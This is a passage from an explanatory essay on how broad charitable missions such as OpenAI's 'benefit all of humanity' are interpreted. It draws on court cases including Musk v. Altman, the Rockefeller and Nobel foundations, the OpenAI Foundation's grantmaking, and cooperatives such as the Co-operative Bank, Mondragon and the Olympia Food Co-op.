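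A purpose this broad is also unlikely to fail in the way cy-près requires. A trust to repair one bridge fails when the bridge collapses, but there will nearly always be something an organisation can do to help AGI benefit humanity. Michael Dorff, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, made this point against OpenAI's plans to restructure in 2025. In remarks that Meyer quotes, he said that a nonprofit can supposedly change its purpose only when the old one is defunct, and that OpenAI's was not. The mission's breadth therefore makes it hard to abandon openly, but does much less to stop directors from changing how they pursue it.

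### Which disputes judges decide

Judges do overrule a charity's board when the charity's stated purpose is specific. The Catholic sisters behind Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles wanted to lease the hospital to another operator and spend the rent on clinics for the poor. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California appeal court held that their nonprofit had to keep running a hospital, because that was the main purpose in its articles of incorporation. The clinics were also charitable and might have helped more people. The plan would probably have been lawful if the articles had said "health" instead of "hospital".

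Judges also intervene when directors have a personal stake in a decision. In 1974 a federal judge in Washington, DC, found that directors of Sibley Memorial Hospital had breached their duties. They had left large sums of the hospital's money in accounts that paid little or no interest, at banks where some of them held positions. The judge didn't need a theory of how a hospital should benefit the public to see what was wrong with this.

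When neither a definite word nor a conflict of interest is involved, judges mostly defer. Two English cases about charities' investments show how far that deference can extend. In 1991 the Bishop of Oxford asked a court to declare that the Church Commissioners, who manage the Church of England's assets, should give Christian ethics more weight when they invested, even at some financial cost. The Commissioners already avoided companies that mainly dealt in arms, gambling, alcohol or tobacco. The judge accepted that a charity should avoid an investment that directly conflicts with its purpose, as tobacco shares would for a cancer research charity. But he would not make the Commissioners go further on questions where sincere Christians disagreed.

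In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022), the trustees of two environmental charities wanted to go much further. They planned to sell any investment that did not fit the Paris Agreement on climate change, which could have ruled out more than half of all listed companies. The High Court let them do it because they had reasonably weighed the likely financial loss against their purposes. The trustees therefore won in both cases, though one group took a cautious view of what its purpose required and the other took an ambitious one. A lawyer could use the two judgments to advise a charity on how to make a decision about its investments, but not on what to decide.

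The dispute between the safety team and the product team would probably end the same way. Suppose an attorney general sued a nonprofit AI developer for releasing its model in March instead of June. The judge would ask whether any director stood to profit from the earlier date, whether the board had read the test results, and whether the certificate prohibited the release. If the board had acted honestly and carefully, it would win. It would also have won if it had chosen June and been sued over the delay.

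Courts have good reasons for this restraint. Judges know less than a board about testing AI models, and a judge who chose between two honest readings of "humanity" would be imposing a personal view, much as Judge Thompson feared trustees would. The drawback is that an unwise decision can still be lawful.

### Musk's two terms

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding purpose in *Musk v. Altman*. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and withdrew the case that June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's objections. In August he sued again in federal court. The defendants included OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its largest outside investor, Microsoft. Musk also asked California's attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, as a relator, but the attorney general refused.

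Musk then asked the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to block OpenAI's planned restructuring until a trial, and in March 2025 she declined. Such an order normally requires a strong likelihood that the person asking for it will win, and she called Musk's chances on the charitable trust claim "a toss-up". Meyer explains that nobody had drawn up a contract or a document setting out the terms of Musk's gifts, so the claim depended on the founders' emails to each other. But if the gifts had created a trust, the judge said, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs", and she offered a fast trial.

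In the same ruling, she dismissed Musk's claim that OpenAI was planning a self-dealing transaction, one in which its own directors had a financial interest. Judges are more willing to examine this type of wrong than any other. But neither Musk nor his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, still had a role there, so neither had standing, the legal right to bring that claim. Musk's case now rested mainly on his position as a donor.

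That October, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reject Musk's remaining claims about its founding without holding a trial. It argued that his gifts had served only its general purposes. Whenever his lawyers had to name the restrictions on his gifts, OpenAI said, they listed commitments already in its certificate of incorporation and its Charter. Everyone who gives to a charity can expect it to follow its stated purposes, so on this argument Musk had no term of his own to enforce. OpenAI added that its tax filings and audited accounts had reported no restricted gifts, and that Musk had access to them and did not object.

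The breadth of the mission thus became part of OpenAI's defence, because the more closely Musk's terms matched OpenAI's public promises to everyone, the weaker his claim to enforce them as a donor. OpenAI did not deny that its purposes are binding. Its motion cites a 1953 decision in which California's highest court treated everything a charitable corporation owns as held in trust for its declared purposes. But OpenAI argued that enforcing that trust is normally up to the attorney general, who had already refused to let Musk sue in the state's name.

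When OpenAI amended its certificate in April 2020, it also loosened its promise about open source, saying only that it would "seek to distribute" its technology "when applicable". A company that sells subscriptions distributes its technology, so the new wording rules out much less than the old wording did. Musk made most of his gifts in 2016 and 2017, under the old wording, but he kept paying for OpenAI's offices until September 2020.

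Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case. In her order of January 2026, she relied on two California decisions to explain why a donor like Musk had standing. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), some trustees of a college of osteopathy sued to stop the majority from turning it into a conventional medical school. California's highest court let them sue, partly because the attorney general cannot watch every charity. In a 2005 case, a donor had funded a university professorship in heart and chest surgery on condition that the professor's work support basic research. When the university failed to appoint a qualified surgeon, an appeal court let the donor sue. OpenAI pointed out that the older Restatement of trust law had barred donors from suing over charitable trusts and argued that California had never adopted the newer version, which allows it, but the judge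 disagreed.

OpenAI also objected that most of Musk's $38 million had passed through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gives up ownership of the money but can recommend which charities should receive it. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore lost any legal interest in the money before it reached OpenAI. The judge replied that this view would make "a large swath of charitable trusts" harder to enforce, according to FindLaw's copy of the order.

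She rejected the idea that the purpose a donor sets for a gift must add something to the charity's own mission. She noted that a gift for medical research creates a trust even if it goes to a hospital that exists partly to do such research. By the same reasoning, a donor could presumably give money to OpenAI on the express condition that it be used to make AGI benefit humanity. That trust would be valid, but a judge still couldn't tell which release date would breach it.

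Musk's lawyers relied on two terms, open source and nonprofit status, and did not ask the court to enforce a condition as broad as "benefit all of humanity". The two terms are much easier to check, because anyone can find out whether OpenAI has published a model's weights or whether investors own shares in the company that sells it.

Even these terms have debatable cases. A laboratory that publishes its older models and withholds its newest could call itself partly open, and the certificate's "when applicable" allows more exceptions. OpenAI, Inc., the organisation Musk gave to, has always been a nonprofit, but in 2019 it moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into a for-profit subsidiary. After the trial, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, still described OpenAI as a "not-for-profit, mission-driven organization". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared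 it to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. Both descriptions are in Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). To choose between them, a court would have had to decide whether "remain a nonprofit" refers to the parent organisation's legal status or to where the work and the money go.

The evidence about what the founders agreed was mixed. In September 2017 Musk emailed his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". But Musk had also proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla,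 his car company, "as its cash cow", which suggests he would consider commercial arrangements too. The judge concluded that only a trial could settle whether Musk had attached the two terms.

### A verdict about dates

Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April 2026, days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Two claims against OpenAI remained, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (the claim that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense). Nine jurors in Oakland heard three weeks of testimony, but their role was advisory and the final decision was the judge's.

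The first question on the verdict form was whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, starting when he discovered the breach or should have discovered it. He filed the case in August 2024, so the claim was too late if the three years began before August 2021. Most of the events the two sides argued about happened before then, according to the dates in FindLaw's copy of the January order.

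| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for a for-profit company |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the company, which can pay investors a capped return |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion |
| September 2020 | Musk writes publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| **August 2021** | **Earliest discovery date for a claim in time** |
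| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| August 2024 | Musk files the federal lawsuit |

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and had concealed how much. The cap on investors' returns, for instance, was above $250 billion, and there was no evidence that Altman had told Musk the figure. Musk said the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only when Microsoft invested in 2023. OpenAI replied that Musk had known the essentials by 2019.

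This dispute shows why it is hard to enforce a purpose that an organisation can abandon gradually. If a charity promises never to sell a particular building, the breach happens on the day of the sale, and the three-year period for suing clearly starts then. When a laboratory gradually stops being open and nonprofit, no single day marks the breach, so a donor who sues at the first sign of change may have too little evidence, and one who waits until the change is obvious may be too late.

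On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jurors found that Musk had brought both of his claims too late. Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, along with a related one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's view (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

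The two sides described the result differently. Savitt called it "a substantive one" because, in his view, it meant that Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Molo stressed that there was no finding on whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Savitt was right that a ruling on timing depends on facts, in this case what Musk knew and when, but the jurors did not have to decide why he had waited. Molo was right that they left the trust question open. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether he had attached the two terms or whether OpenAI had broken them. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, call a verdict of this kind "a statement about timing, not purpose". The case therefore does not prove that OpenAI kept to its mission or that it abandoned it.

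A win for Musk would not have settled what the mission requires either. He wanted the court to reverse OpenAI's for-profit structure, direct as much as $150 billion to a charitable trust, and remove Altman from the board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The people left in charge would still have had to decide how much testing a new model needs. The claims the judge set aside for a later phase are unlikely to resolve that question, because they mostly concern competition law and advertising.

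Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality" (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on an appeal by early December 2026. Appeal judges rarely overturn a finding of fact supported by substantial evidence, and Murray and Andhov expect them to consider only a narrow point, such as when a reasonable person would have realised that OpenAI had changed. If Musk won on that point, the case would probably return to the trial court to decide whether a trust existed and whether OpenAI broke it.

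Murray and Andhov take the case to show how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. Musk had given OpenAI more than a quarter of the $133 million it received in donations between 2016 and 2020, and he could afford years of litigation. Few other donors could have got as far as a trial. An attorney general has a stronger legal position, because they don't need to prove that a gift carried a special condition and, in California, they have ten years to sue over a charitable trust instead of three. But when the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, they negotiated conditions with the company and did not ask a judge to rule on what the mission requires.

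## How do foundations turn "the well-being of mankind" into choices?

Unlike judges, the people who run a foundation have to work out what its purpose requires, because they must spend its money on something. Foundations have worked under purposes about as broad as OpenAI's for more than a century. The two best known are John D. Rockefeller's and Alfred Nobel's.

### From a clause to a clinic

The New York act that created the Rockefeller Foundation, reprinted in the foundation's *Charter* (1913), gives the foundation's purpose as "to promote the well-being of mankind throughout the world". The act lists some means, such as research, publication and missionary work, then allows any others that "shall seem expedient to its members or trustees". It rules out private profit and very little else. By March 1914 John D. Rockefeller had given the foundation $100 million.

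The Rockefeller Foundation's trustees first met on 22 May 1913 and chose their first programme five weeks later. According to the foundation's *Annual Report 1913-14* (1915), they looked for work with "the largest probability of permanent and far-reaching usefulness" and agreed that public health was the surest prospect. They began with hookworm, a parasite that spreads through soil polluted with human waste and leaves people weak and anaemic.

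They gave their reasons in a resolution of 27 June. An earlier Rockefeller commission had found more than two million infected people in the American South and had treated more than 500,000. The disease was easy to diagnose, cure and prevent, and local doctors and officials were eager to help. More than a billion people lived in regions where it was common, and almost nobody was fighting it in the worst-affected ones.

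The trustees argued that hookworm was widespread, neglected and curable with a treatment they already knew, not that it did more harm than malaria, hunger or war. They supplied these tests themselves, as the charter contains none of them. A different board could have used the same clause about "the well-being of mankind" to start with schools.

They then created an International Health Commission to do the work. It could choose its own methods, but every year it had to report its spending and submit the next year's budget for approval. Its director, Wickliffe Rose, visited London, and the colonial authorities invited him to Britain's tropical colonies. By the end of 1914 the commission was working in Egypt, five British colonies in and around the Caribbean, and four Central American countries. It had examined 37,902 people and treated 19,425. In the Malay States, most of the people Rose consulted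 first wanted to know whether hookworm or malaria did more to weaken the population, so the foundation appointed a special commission to study the question.

Each step replaced an unanswerable question with an answerable one. The trustees could not measure whether mankind was better off after eighteen months, but they could count the patients, compare the number with the cost, and approve a smaller budget if the results disappointed them.

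The clause did not keep them to this plan. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Precursors to a New Philanthropy, 1892-1913* describes the gifts of the first four years as so varied that they had little unifying theme. John D. Rockefeller Jr., the foundation's first president, and the Rockefeller adviser Frederick Gates had meant to attack the root causes of suffering and avoid relief. Then the First World War began, and the foundation spent $22.5 million on relief. Both policies promoted the well-being of mankind. Over time the health staff settled on rules that were much more selective than the charter, and the rest of the foundation adopted them. Under these rules, staff cooperated with governments, chose problems they could solve, and ran demonstrations that governments could later take over.

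### The objections in Congress

Rockefeller originally wanted a charter from Congress. A senator introduced the bill in March 1910, while the federal government was suing to break up Standard Oil. The bill's wording was even broader than the later New York act's, since it included "any and all of the elements of human progress". *Democracy & Philanthropy* (Abrahamson, Hurst and Shubinski, 2013), a history published by the foundation, describes a fear that the trustees might count monopoly among those elements and spend the money defending Standard Oil. The attorney general, George Wickersham, objected that a few men would control the income from $100 million or more for "general indefinite objects".

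Jacob Gould Schurman, the president of Cornell University, gave a speech about the bill that April and published it as *The Rockefeller Foundation bill* (1910). In a passage that a federal commission later quoted, he said the charter's wording would let the foundation campaign for or against free trade, and for socialism or individualism. It could champion Christianity now and pay to introduce Buddhism a hundred years later. He was not predicting that the foundation would do any of this.

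Rockefeller's lawyer, Starr Murphy, defended the charter's broad purpose before a Senate committee. "The charities of the fourteenth century are not the charities of the twentieth," he said, and living trustees would understand the needs of their own time better than a dead donor could. He added that Congress could amend or repeal the charter if trustees misused the money. His point about living trustees is still the best argument for a broad clause. The Buck Trust's terms were too narrow, tying its money to one rich county.

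In 1911 the Rockefellers offered concessions in a revised bill. It would have capped the foundation's assets at about $100 million and required it to spend all its income each year. The foundation would also have had to spend its capital after 50 years, or after 100 if Congress and two-thirds of the directors agreed. The president, the chief justice, the leaders of both houses of Congress and the presidents of five universities could have vetoed new board members by majority vote.

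The concessions listed by Abrahamson and colleagues limited how much money the trustees would control and for how long, and gave public officials some say over who the trustees were, but none of them narrowed the purpose. That was a sensible response to Schurman's point, because if the words permit almost anything, it matters a great deal who interprets them. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 152 votes to 65 in January 1913, but the Senate ran out of time and it never became law. The Rockefellers then turned to New York, where the legislature approved a charter without opposition and without any of the concessions.

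### Whose well-being?

The objections had been hypothetical until the foundation began to study labour disputes. In April 1914 women and children died at Ludlow, Colorado, in a battle between guards and striking workers of the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company, which the Rockefellers owned. That October the foundation began investigating industrial relations under William Lyon Mackenzie King, a former Canadian minister of labour. The trustees named the conflict in Colorado as one reason for the investigation and promised that it would be "purely objective". At about the same time they shelved a plan for an institute of economic research. Four of their five advisers had suggested that the institute study prices first, a much safer subject than labour disputes.

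The phrase "the well-being of mankind" covers research on the causes of strikes as easily as it covers work on hookworm. But Congress had already set up its own Commission on Industrial Relations, led by the lawyer Frank Walsh, and the commission wanted to know whose well-being the foundation's inquiry would serve. It sent the foundation two questionnaires and summoned several trustees to public hearings.

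The commission's staff found a damaging letter inviting King to join the Rockefellers. It said that Rockefeller Jr. and the foundation's secretary wanted his help in "their purely corporate capacity as owners and directors of large industries". The staff also reported that King would not publish his findings about Colorado, and that most trustees of the Rockefeller charities were salaried employees of Rockefeller or of the charities themselves. The New York Times' *Rockefeller Says He Tries to Be Fair* (1915) reports that King accompanied Rockefeller Jr. to his May 1915 testimony about the strike. Samuel Gompers, head of the American Federation of Labor, told the commission that nothing the foundation concluded about industry would convince workers, according to the newspaper report *Gompers Assails Foundation*.

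Walsh and three other commissioners signed the staff's report, which called the foundation's move into industrial relations a menace to the nation. The other five signed a different report, so the commission as a whole never endorsed these accusations. The Rockefeller Foundation complained that the questions had been about "supposed dangers of abuse" and not about anything it had done. That was a fair answer about its health work, which had a good record, but a poor one about King's inquiry. The foundation's president had a stake in the company whose strike had helped to prompt that research, so even an honest finding that suited employers would have looked bought.

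The trustees eventually ended the inquiry and concentrated on medicine and public health. They also decided to avoid propaganda on social and political questions, "however disinterested". Research on society moved to a separate Rockefeller charity, the Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial, which from 1922 supported work in universities and independent institutes. When the two organisations merged in 1929, the foundation had changed its subjects, methods and choice of researchers, but the merger agreement repeated the 1913 purpose word for word.

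Warren Weaver, who later directed the foundation's work in the natural sciences, explained why health had been the safer choice. He said there was no more need to ask people whether they wanted to be cured of a disease than whether they wanted their plumbing fixed. Curing hookworm promotes well-being under almost any definition, but the right response to a strike depends on the definition. A foundation can work only on problems like hookworm and leave problems like strikes to others. An AI developer has less freedom to do this, since it has to decide whether to release each model it builds, however much people disagree about the benefits.

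### Nobel's five questions

In his 1895 will, Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, left most of his fortune to fund annual prizes for those who had conferred the "greatest benefit to humankind" during the preceding year. If the will had given no further instructions, someone would have had to decide each year whether, for example, a vaccine had done more good than a novel.

Nobel avoided this by dividing the income into five equal parts, for physics, chemistry, physiology or medicine, literature, and peace. He named the institution that would award each prize and gave each prize a narrower test. The physics prize, for example, is for the most important discovery or invention in physics. The physicists who award it never have to compare a discovery in physics with one in medicine, and in practice they do not have to measure benefit at all.

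The Nobel Foundation's statutes, which date from 1900, let the judges reward older work whose importance has only recently become clear. Taken literally, "the preceding year" would have forced them to assess discoveries within months. In 2013, François Englert and Peter Higgs shared the physics prize for a theory they had published in 1964 that experiments confirmed in 2012. The statutes also limit how many people can share a prize and allow the judges to withhold one if no candidate is good enough.

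Nobel committees invite nominations and consult experts, and the awarding bodies then make a choice that nobody can appeal. This process produces a decision every autumn, but the records stay secret for at least 50 years, so outsiders have little way to check the decision. The choice can also be badly wrong. In 1949 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz shared the medicine prize for developing the lobotomy, a brain operation that doctors later largely abandoned because of the damage it did.

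The peace prize has the most definite wording of the five. It goes to whoever has done the most or best for "fellowship among nations", for abolishing or reducing standing armies, and for holding and promoting peace congresses. A five-person committee chosen by Norway's parliament awards it, and has honoured work on human rights, climate change and food. The 1970 laureate, Norman Borlaug, bred high-yielding wheat in a programme that the Rockefeller Foundation had started in Mexico.

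The Norwegian lawyer Fredrik Heffermehl argued that many of these awards broke the terms of the will. In *The Nobel Peace Prize* (2010), he read the three phrases as describing one movement, the 1890s campaign for disarmament and for international law in place of armies. Nobel knew that campaign through his friend Bertha von Suttner, an Austrian peace activist, and his will calls the intended winners "champions of peace". On this reading, the committee had to find people working to end the military system, not just people whose good causes might make the world more peaceful. Heffermehl also thought a committee made up largely of former politicians was badly suited to this task.

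The committee's defenders answered that the meaning of peace develops. Its secretary, Geir Lundestad, argued that fighting climate change is closely connected to fellowship among nations. The argument has some force, because peace congresses matter much less than they did in 1895, and a committee that treated them as essential would have few candidates. But almost any humanitarian work promotes fellowship among nations if interpreted generously enough, and then the other two phrases exclude nobody.

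Early in 2012, the Stockholm County Administrative Board, which supervises foundations in the Swedish capital, examined a complaint from Heffermehl. It closed the case in March without acting against the Nobel Foundation or ruling on whether particular winners had deserved their prizes. But it concluded that the foundation's directors were responsible for making sure that every prize followed Nobel's will, including the peace prize, which is awarded in Norway. That October the peace prize went to the European Union. Three earlier laureates, including Archbishop Desmond Tutu, protested that the EU was not one of the champions of peace Nobel had in mind.

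Like a court reviewing a charity, the authority let the people in charge decide what the words meant. Heffermehl still had a better case than he could have built on "greatest benefit to humankind" alone, because anyone can look up whether a laureate worked to reduce armies and use the answer as evidence of whether the prize fits the will. It is hard to imagine a similar complaint that a discovery in particle physics was not the one that most benefited humankind. The narrower wording made criticism possible, but the committee did not change course in response.

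### The OpenAI Foundation's programmes

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's company, but it also gives money away, and in that role it resembles the early Rockefeller Foundation. Its website lists three initial programmes: Life Sciences and Curing Diseases, AI Resilience (technical work to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks), and Civil Society and Philanthropy. In September 2026 it announced projects on public health data, forecasting for small farmers and voice technology.

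The sums are large, though small compared with what the foundation owns. In a report on OpenAI's first months under its new structure, Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, OpenAI announced a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience. That December, the foundation named 208 nonprofits that would share $40.5 million from a fund for community groups. In March 2026, it said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last 25 years.

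Not For Private Gain judged the choice of programmes consistent with the mission but the pace too slow. A billion dollars is about 0.5% of the stake, while US law would require an ordinary private foundation to pay out roughly 5%, or $10 billion. A new foundation has good reasons to start small. Murphy told the Senate that Rockefeller usually did so and gave more once something worked. But Rockefeller did not expect the world to change within a year or two, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he expects the company to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, a slow start would do much more harm. The mission doesn't set a pace for spending, so the right pace depends on how fast AI is expected to advance.

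The mission is somewhat more selective than Rockefeller's. Handing out mosquito nets would be hard to defend as a way to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, while using AI to find new malaria drugs would be easier to defend. But the mission provides no guidance on how much should go to curing diseases and how much to reducing AI's risks.

Critics have again asked whose well-being the money serves. In June 2026 the foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to pay for their own partnerships from company funds. Not For Private Gain worries that the foundation is paying for things that OpenAI's company would otherwise have bought itself. Its evidence is much weaker than Walsh's, since it cites nothing like the letter to King. Still, helping workers displaced by AI could be both a good use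 of charitable money and good public relations for a company that sells AI, and the mission provides no way to separate the two.

### Why a release is harder than a grant

Foundations can work with broad purposes partly because they can divide their money. In 1914 the Rockefeller trustees paid for hookworm clinics, food for Belgium and a shared headquarters for missionary societies, and they never had to decide which of these did the most for mankind. The three directors in the invented release decision, who disagreed about what "all of humanity" means, could split a grants budget in the same way, but they can't divide the decision to release a model.

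A funder can also stop giving. When German troops drove professors from the University of Louvain, the Rockefeller trustees supported them at a rate of $20,000 a year, but only for three months at first, then for three more. A programme can survive even a dispute over its funder's influence. From 1906 the General Education Board, another Rockefeller charity, helped to pay for government agents who taught better farming in the American South. In 1914 Congress objected to the private influence, took over the programme and barred the board from it, but the teaching continued.

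An AI developer can copy some of this. If it runs a model on its own computers, it can start with a few thousand users, study what happens and withdraw the model if the results are bad. It cannot withdraw the model after publishing the weights, because other people will have copies. Even a small trial gives rivals an idea of what is possible, and withdrawing the model does not undo that. If the safety team worries that the model could cause a catastrophe, a trial reduces the danger only if the early signs are visible and the developer acts on them in time.

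Competition further weakens the comparison between foundations and AI developers. If another charity had cured hookworm in Egypt first, the Rockefeller trustees could have welcomed the result and spent their money in Ceylon instead. A developer that waits while a rival releases first may lose customers and investors, and perhaps its influence over how the technology develops. The people affected by AI also have less say. Rose went where governments invited him, and patients could refuse treatment, but someone who never uses a model can still be harmed by what others do with it.

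## How do cooperatives settle what a broad purpose requires?

The people the Rockefeller Foundation tried to help had no control over it. A cooperative, by contrast, belongs to the people who use it or work in it, such as a grocery's shoppers or a factory's workers, and each member usually has one vote. When members disagree about what the cooperative's purpose requires, they can vote on the question.

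Most cooperatives subscribe to seven principles that the International Co-operative Alliance, the movement's worldwide body, adopted in 1995. Agaric's *Cooperative Principles* traces them to a cooperative founded in Rochdale, England, in 1844. Six mostly concern how cooperatives run themselves and deal with each other: open membership, democratic control, members' economic participation, independence, education, and cooperation among cooperatives. The seventh, "concern for community", is about people outside the cooperatives.

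The International Co-operative Alliance's *Guidance Notes to the Co-operative Principles* states that cooperatives work for "the sustainable development of their communities" "through policies approved by their members". The first phrase is nearly as vague as "benefit all of humanity", since it leaves open who belongs to the community and what counts as development. The second phrase specifies who decides, which OpenAI's mission does not.

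The guidance on the seventh principle, which is about community, has not narrowed it much. One aim of the International Co-operative Alliance's *DRAFT Guidance Notes* (2014) was to establish the "irreducible core" of each principle. During the consultation, Bibby (2014) asked that the note on the seventh cover more than the environment. The final guidance still concentrates on sustainability, according to Myers (2019), while cooperatives have applied the principle through educational work, volunteering, grants and donations.

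The International Co-operative Alliance has been more definite about trade with non-members, one of the matters in its *Full List of the Matters highlighted ‘for future consideration’* (2026). The Alliance says that a cooperative that serves its members should examine why if it trades more with outsiders than with them. This doesn't prohibit such trade, but it lets anyone with the accounts tell when the cooperative owes an explanation.

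The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) took a more drastic approach in 1987. It removed the principles it considered mere good practice and kept three, which don't include concern for community: a cooperative's users own it, control it and benefit from it.

### The Co-operative Bank's list of refusals

Britain's Co-operative Bank was a company that belonged to a cooperative, the shopper-owned Co-operative Group. The bank's account holders had no vote in it, but in 1992 it asked them where they did and did not want it to invest their money. According to Save Our Bank, a customers' campaign, the resulting Ethical Policy promised that their money would not fund human rights abuses, animal testing of cosmetics or arms sales to oppressive regimes.

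One version, *Our Ethical Policy*, gives the share of customers who supported each rule. Between 83% and 88% supported the rules on animal welfare, which excluded fur farming, blood sports and factory farming. About nine in ten agreed that the bank could sometimes decide on issues the policy did not cover.

The Co-op Bank rejected almost £10 million of business in a year when its pre-tax profit was £96.5 million, according to Personnel Today's *Co-op Bank turns away £10m for ethical reasons*. More than half of the refusals by value were on ecological grounds. *Co-op Bank refreshes ethical policy* reports that the bank had turned away £1.4 billion of business since 1992 by the time it updated its ethical policy after a poll in 2014. More than 74,000 customers answered the poll, and the bank added payday lenders and promoters of "irresponsible" gambling to the businesses it refuses.

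The policy also brought in customers. The Independent reported that deposits grew by 13% in 1992, compared with 4% to 5% in a normal year. The bank knew of only 25 customers who had left because of the policy, including factory farming businesses and the masters of local hunts. People who disliked the rules could bank elsewhere and people who liked them had a reason to join, so the high approval figures are weak evidence of wider public opinion. An AI developer that polled only its own users would have the same problem.

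The policy has outlasted two changes of ownership. The bank nearly collapsed in 2013, and outside investors, including hedge funds, took control. Blue and Green Tomorrow's *Co-operative Bank customers to have their say on ethical banking policy* quotes a campaigner who said that ethical screening was by then part of the bank's constitution. Coventry Building Society, a mutual that belongs to its own savers and borrowers, bought the bank in 2025. The Co-operative Bank's *Our values and ethics* still describes the screening and gives the example of an organisation the bank turned away for extracting fossil fuels. It remained uncertain how far the policy would reach, and customers in a survey by Save Our Bank wanted the merged group to screen Coventry's business clients too.

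A list of businesses that a bank will refuse gives little protection to customers it drops for other reasons. In 2015 the Co-operative Bank closed the accounts of several civil society groups, including the Palestine Solidarity Campaign. The Co-operative Bank (2017) admitted, in reply to a report on the closures, that it "fell short of our own standards" in how it had communicated.

Still, the policy ruled out specific options, which OpenAI's mission does not do. A journalist who found a fur farmer among the bank's borrowers could show that the bank had broken its promise without needing a theory of human welfare. Other entries required more judgment, because the bank had to decide, for example, which regimes counted as oppressive. The list also gave no way to rank two acceptable borrowers, so the bank presumably ranked them on ordinary commercial grounds.

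### Mondragon's numbers and the end of Fagor

Mondragon, a group of worker cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country, has expressed part of its commitment to solidarity in numbers. The members of each cooperative vote on the ratio of its highest pay to its lowest. These ratios have mostly ranged from 3:1 to 9:1 and averaged about 5:1. Anyone with the payroll can check whether a cooperative has kept to its ratio, but not whether 5:1 is fairer than 4:1.

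The cooperatives also support each other. They pool part of their profits, pay into common funds and take in workers whom a struggling cooperative can no longer employ. Arando and Arenaza Bengoa (2020), in *Inter-Cooperation Mechanisms in Mondragon*, credit this cooperation with reducing social damage during crises.

In 2013 the group had to decide how far this support should go. Fagor Electrodomésticos, the household appliance cooperative from which Mondragon had grown, had lost money for five years and owed €850 million, according to The Economist's *Trouble in workers’ paradise* (2013). CECOP's *On the current difficulties of Fagor Electrodomésticos, cooperative of the Mondragon Corporation* records that the group put in €70 million that May. In the autumn Fagor asked for €170 million more.

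Mondragon's general council refused, saying that the group had already provided €300 million and that more money for Fagor "would not ensure its business future" (NCEO, *Mondragon's Fagor Cooperative Declares Bankruptcy*). The council promised to help Fagor's 5,600 employees through jobs in other Mondragon cooperatives, early retirement or training. Some workers disagreed with the council and locked themselves in at Edesa, part of the Fagor business. One of them told Fortune that some areas of the business could be viable again (*Defiant Spanish workers stage lock-in, resist layoffs*, 2013).

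The group reaffirmed its values, including "people come first" and solidarity between cooperatives, when it refused Fagor the money. The group may have been sincere, because Fagor's workers could read "people come first" as a reason to save their jobs, while workers elsewhere in the group could read it as a reason not to risk theirs. The values did not specify how much the healthy cooperatives owed to a failing one, so the council relied on a forecast about Fagor's business, much as an AI developer's board would have to rely on a forecast about a model.

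But the council had an advantage the board would lack. Most of the people who stood to lose from its decision belonged to cooperatives in the group, and the group had agreed ways to compensate them. The council also answered to those cooperatives for new spending. In a statement published by GEO, Mondragon promised to submit the projects that would fund its new measures to its next congress, where delegates from the cooperatives vote.

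### The boycott at the Olympia Food Co-op

The mission of the Olympia Food Co-op, a nonprofit with two grocery stores in Washington State, includes making human effects on the earth and its inhabitants "positive and renewing" and encouraging "economic and social justice". Few members would object to these aims, but in 2010 members disagreed bitterly about whether the Co-op should stop selling Israeli goods.

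*Davis v. Cox* (Glasgow, 2020), the judge's opinion that ended the lawsuit over the Co-op's boycott of Israeli goods, describes a 1993 policy that required the staff's unanimous consent to join a nationally or internationally recognised boycott. The staff began to discuss the boycott in 2009 but could not agree. They took the question to the board, which sent it back to them, and they still could not agree. In July 2010 the board voted unanimously for the boycott. It then told members that they could overturn the decision by collecting 300 signatures and winning a vote of the whole membership.

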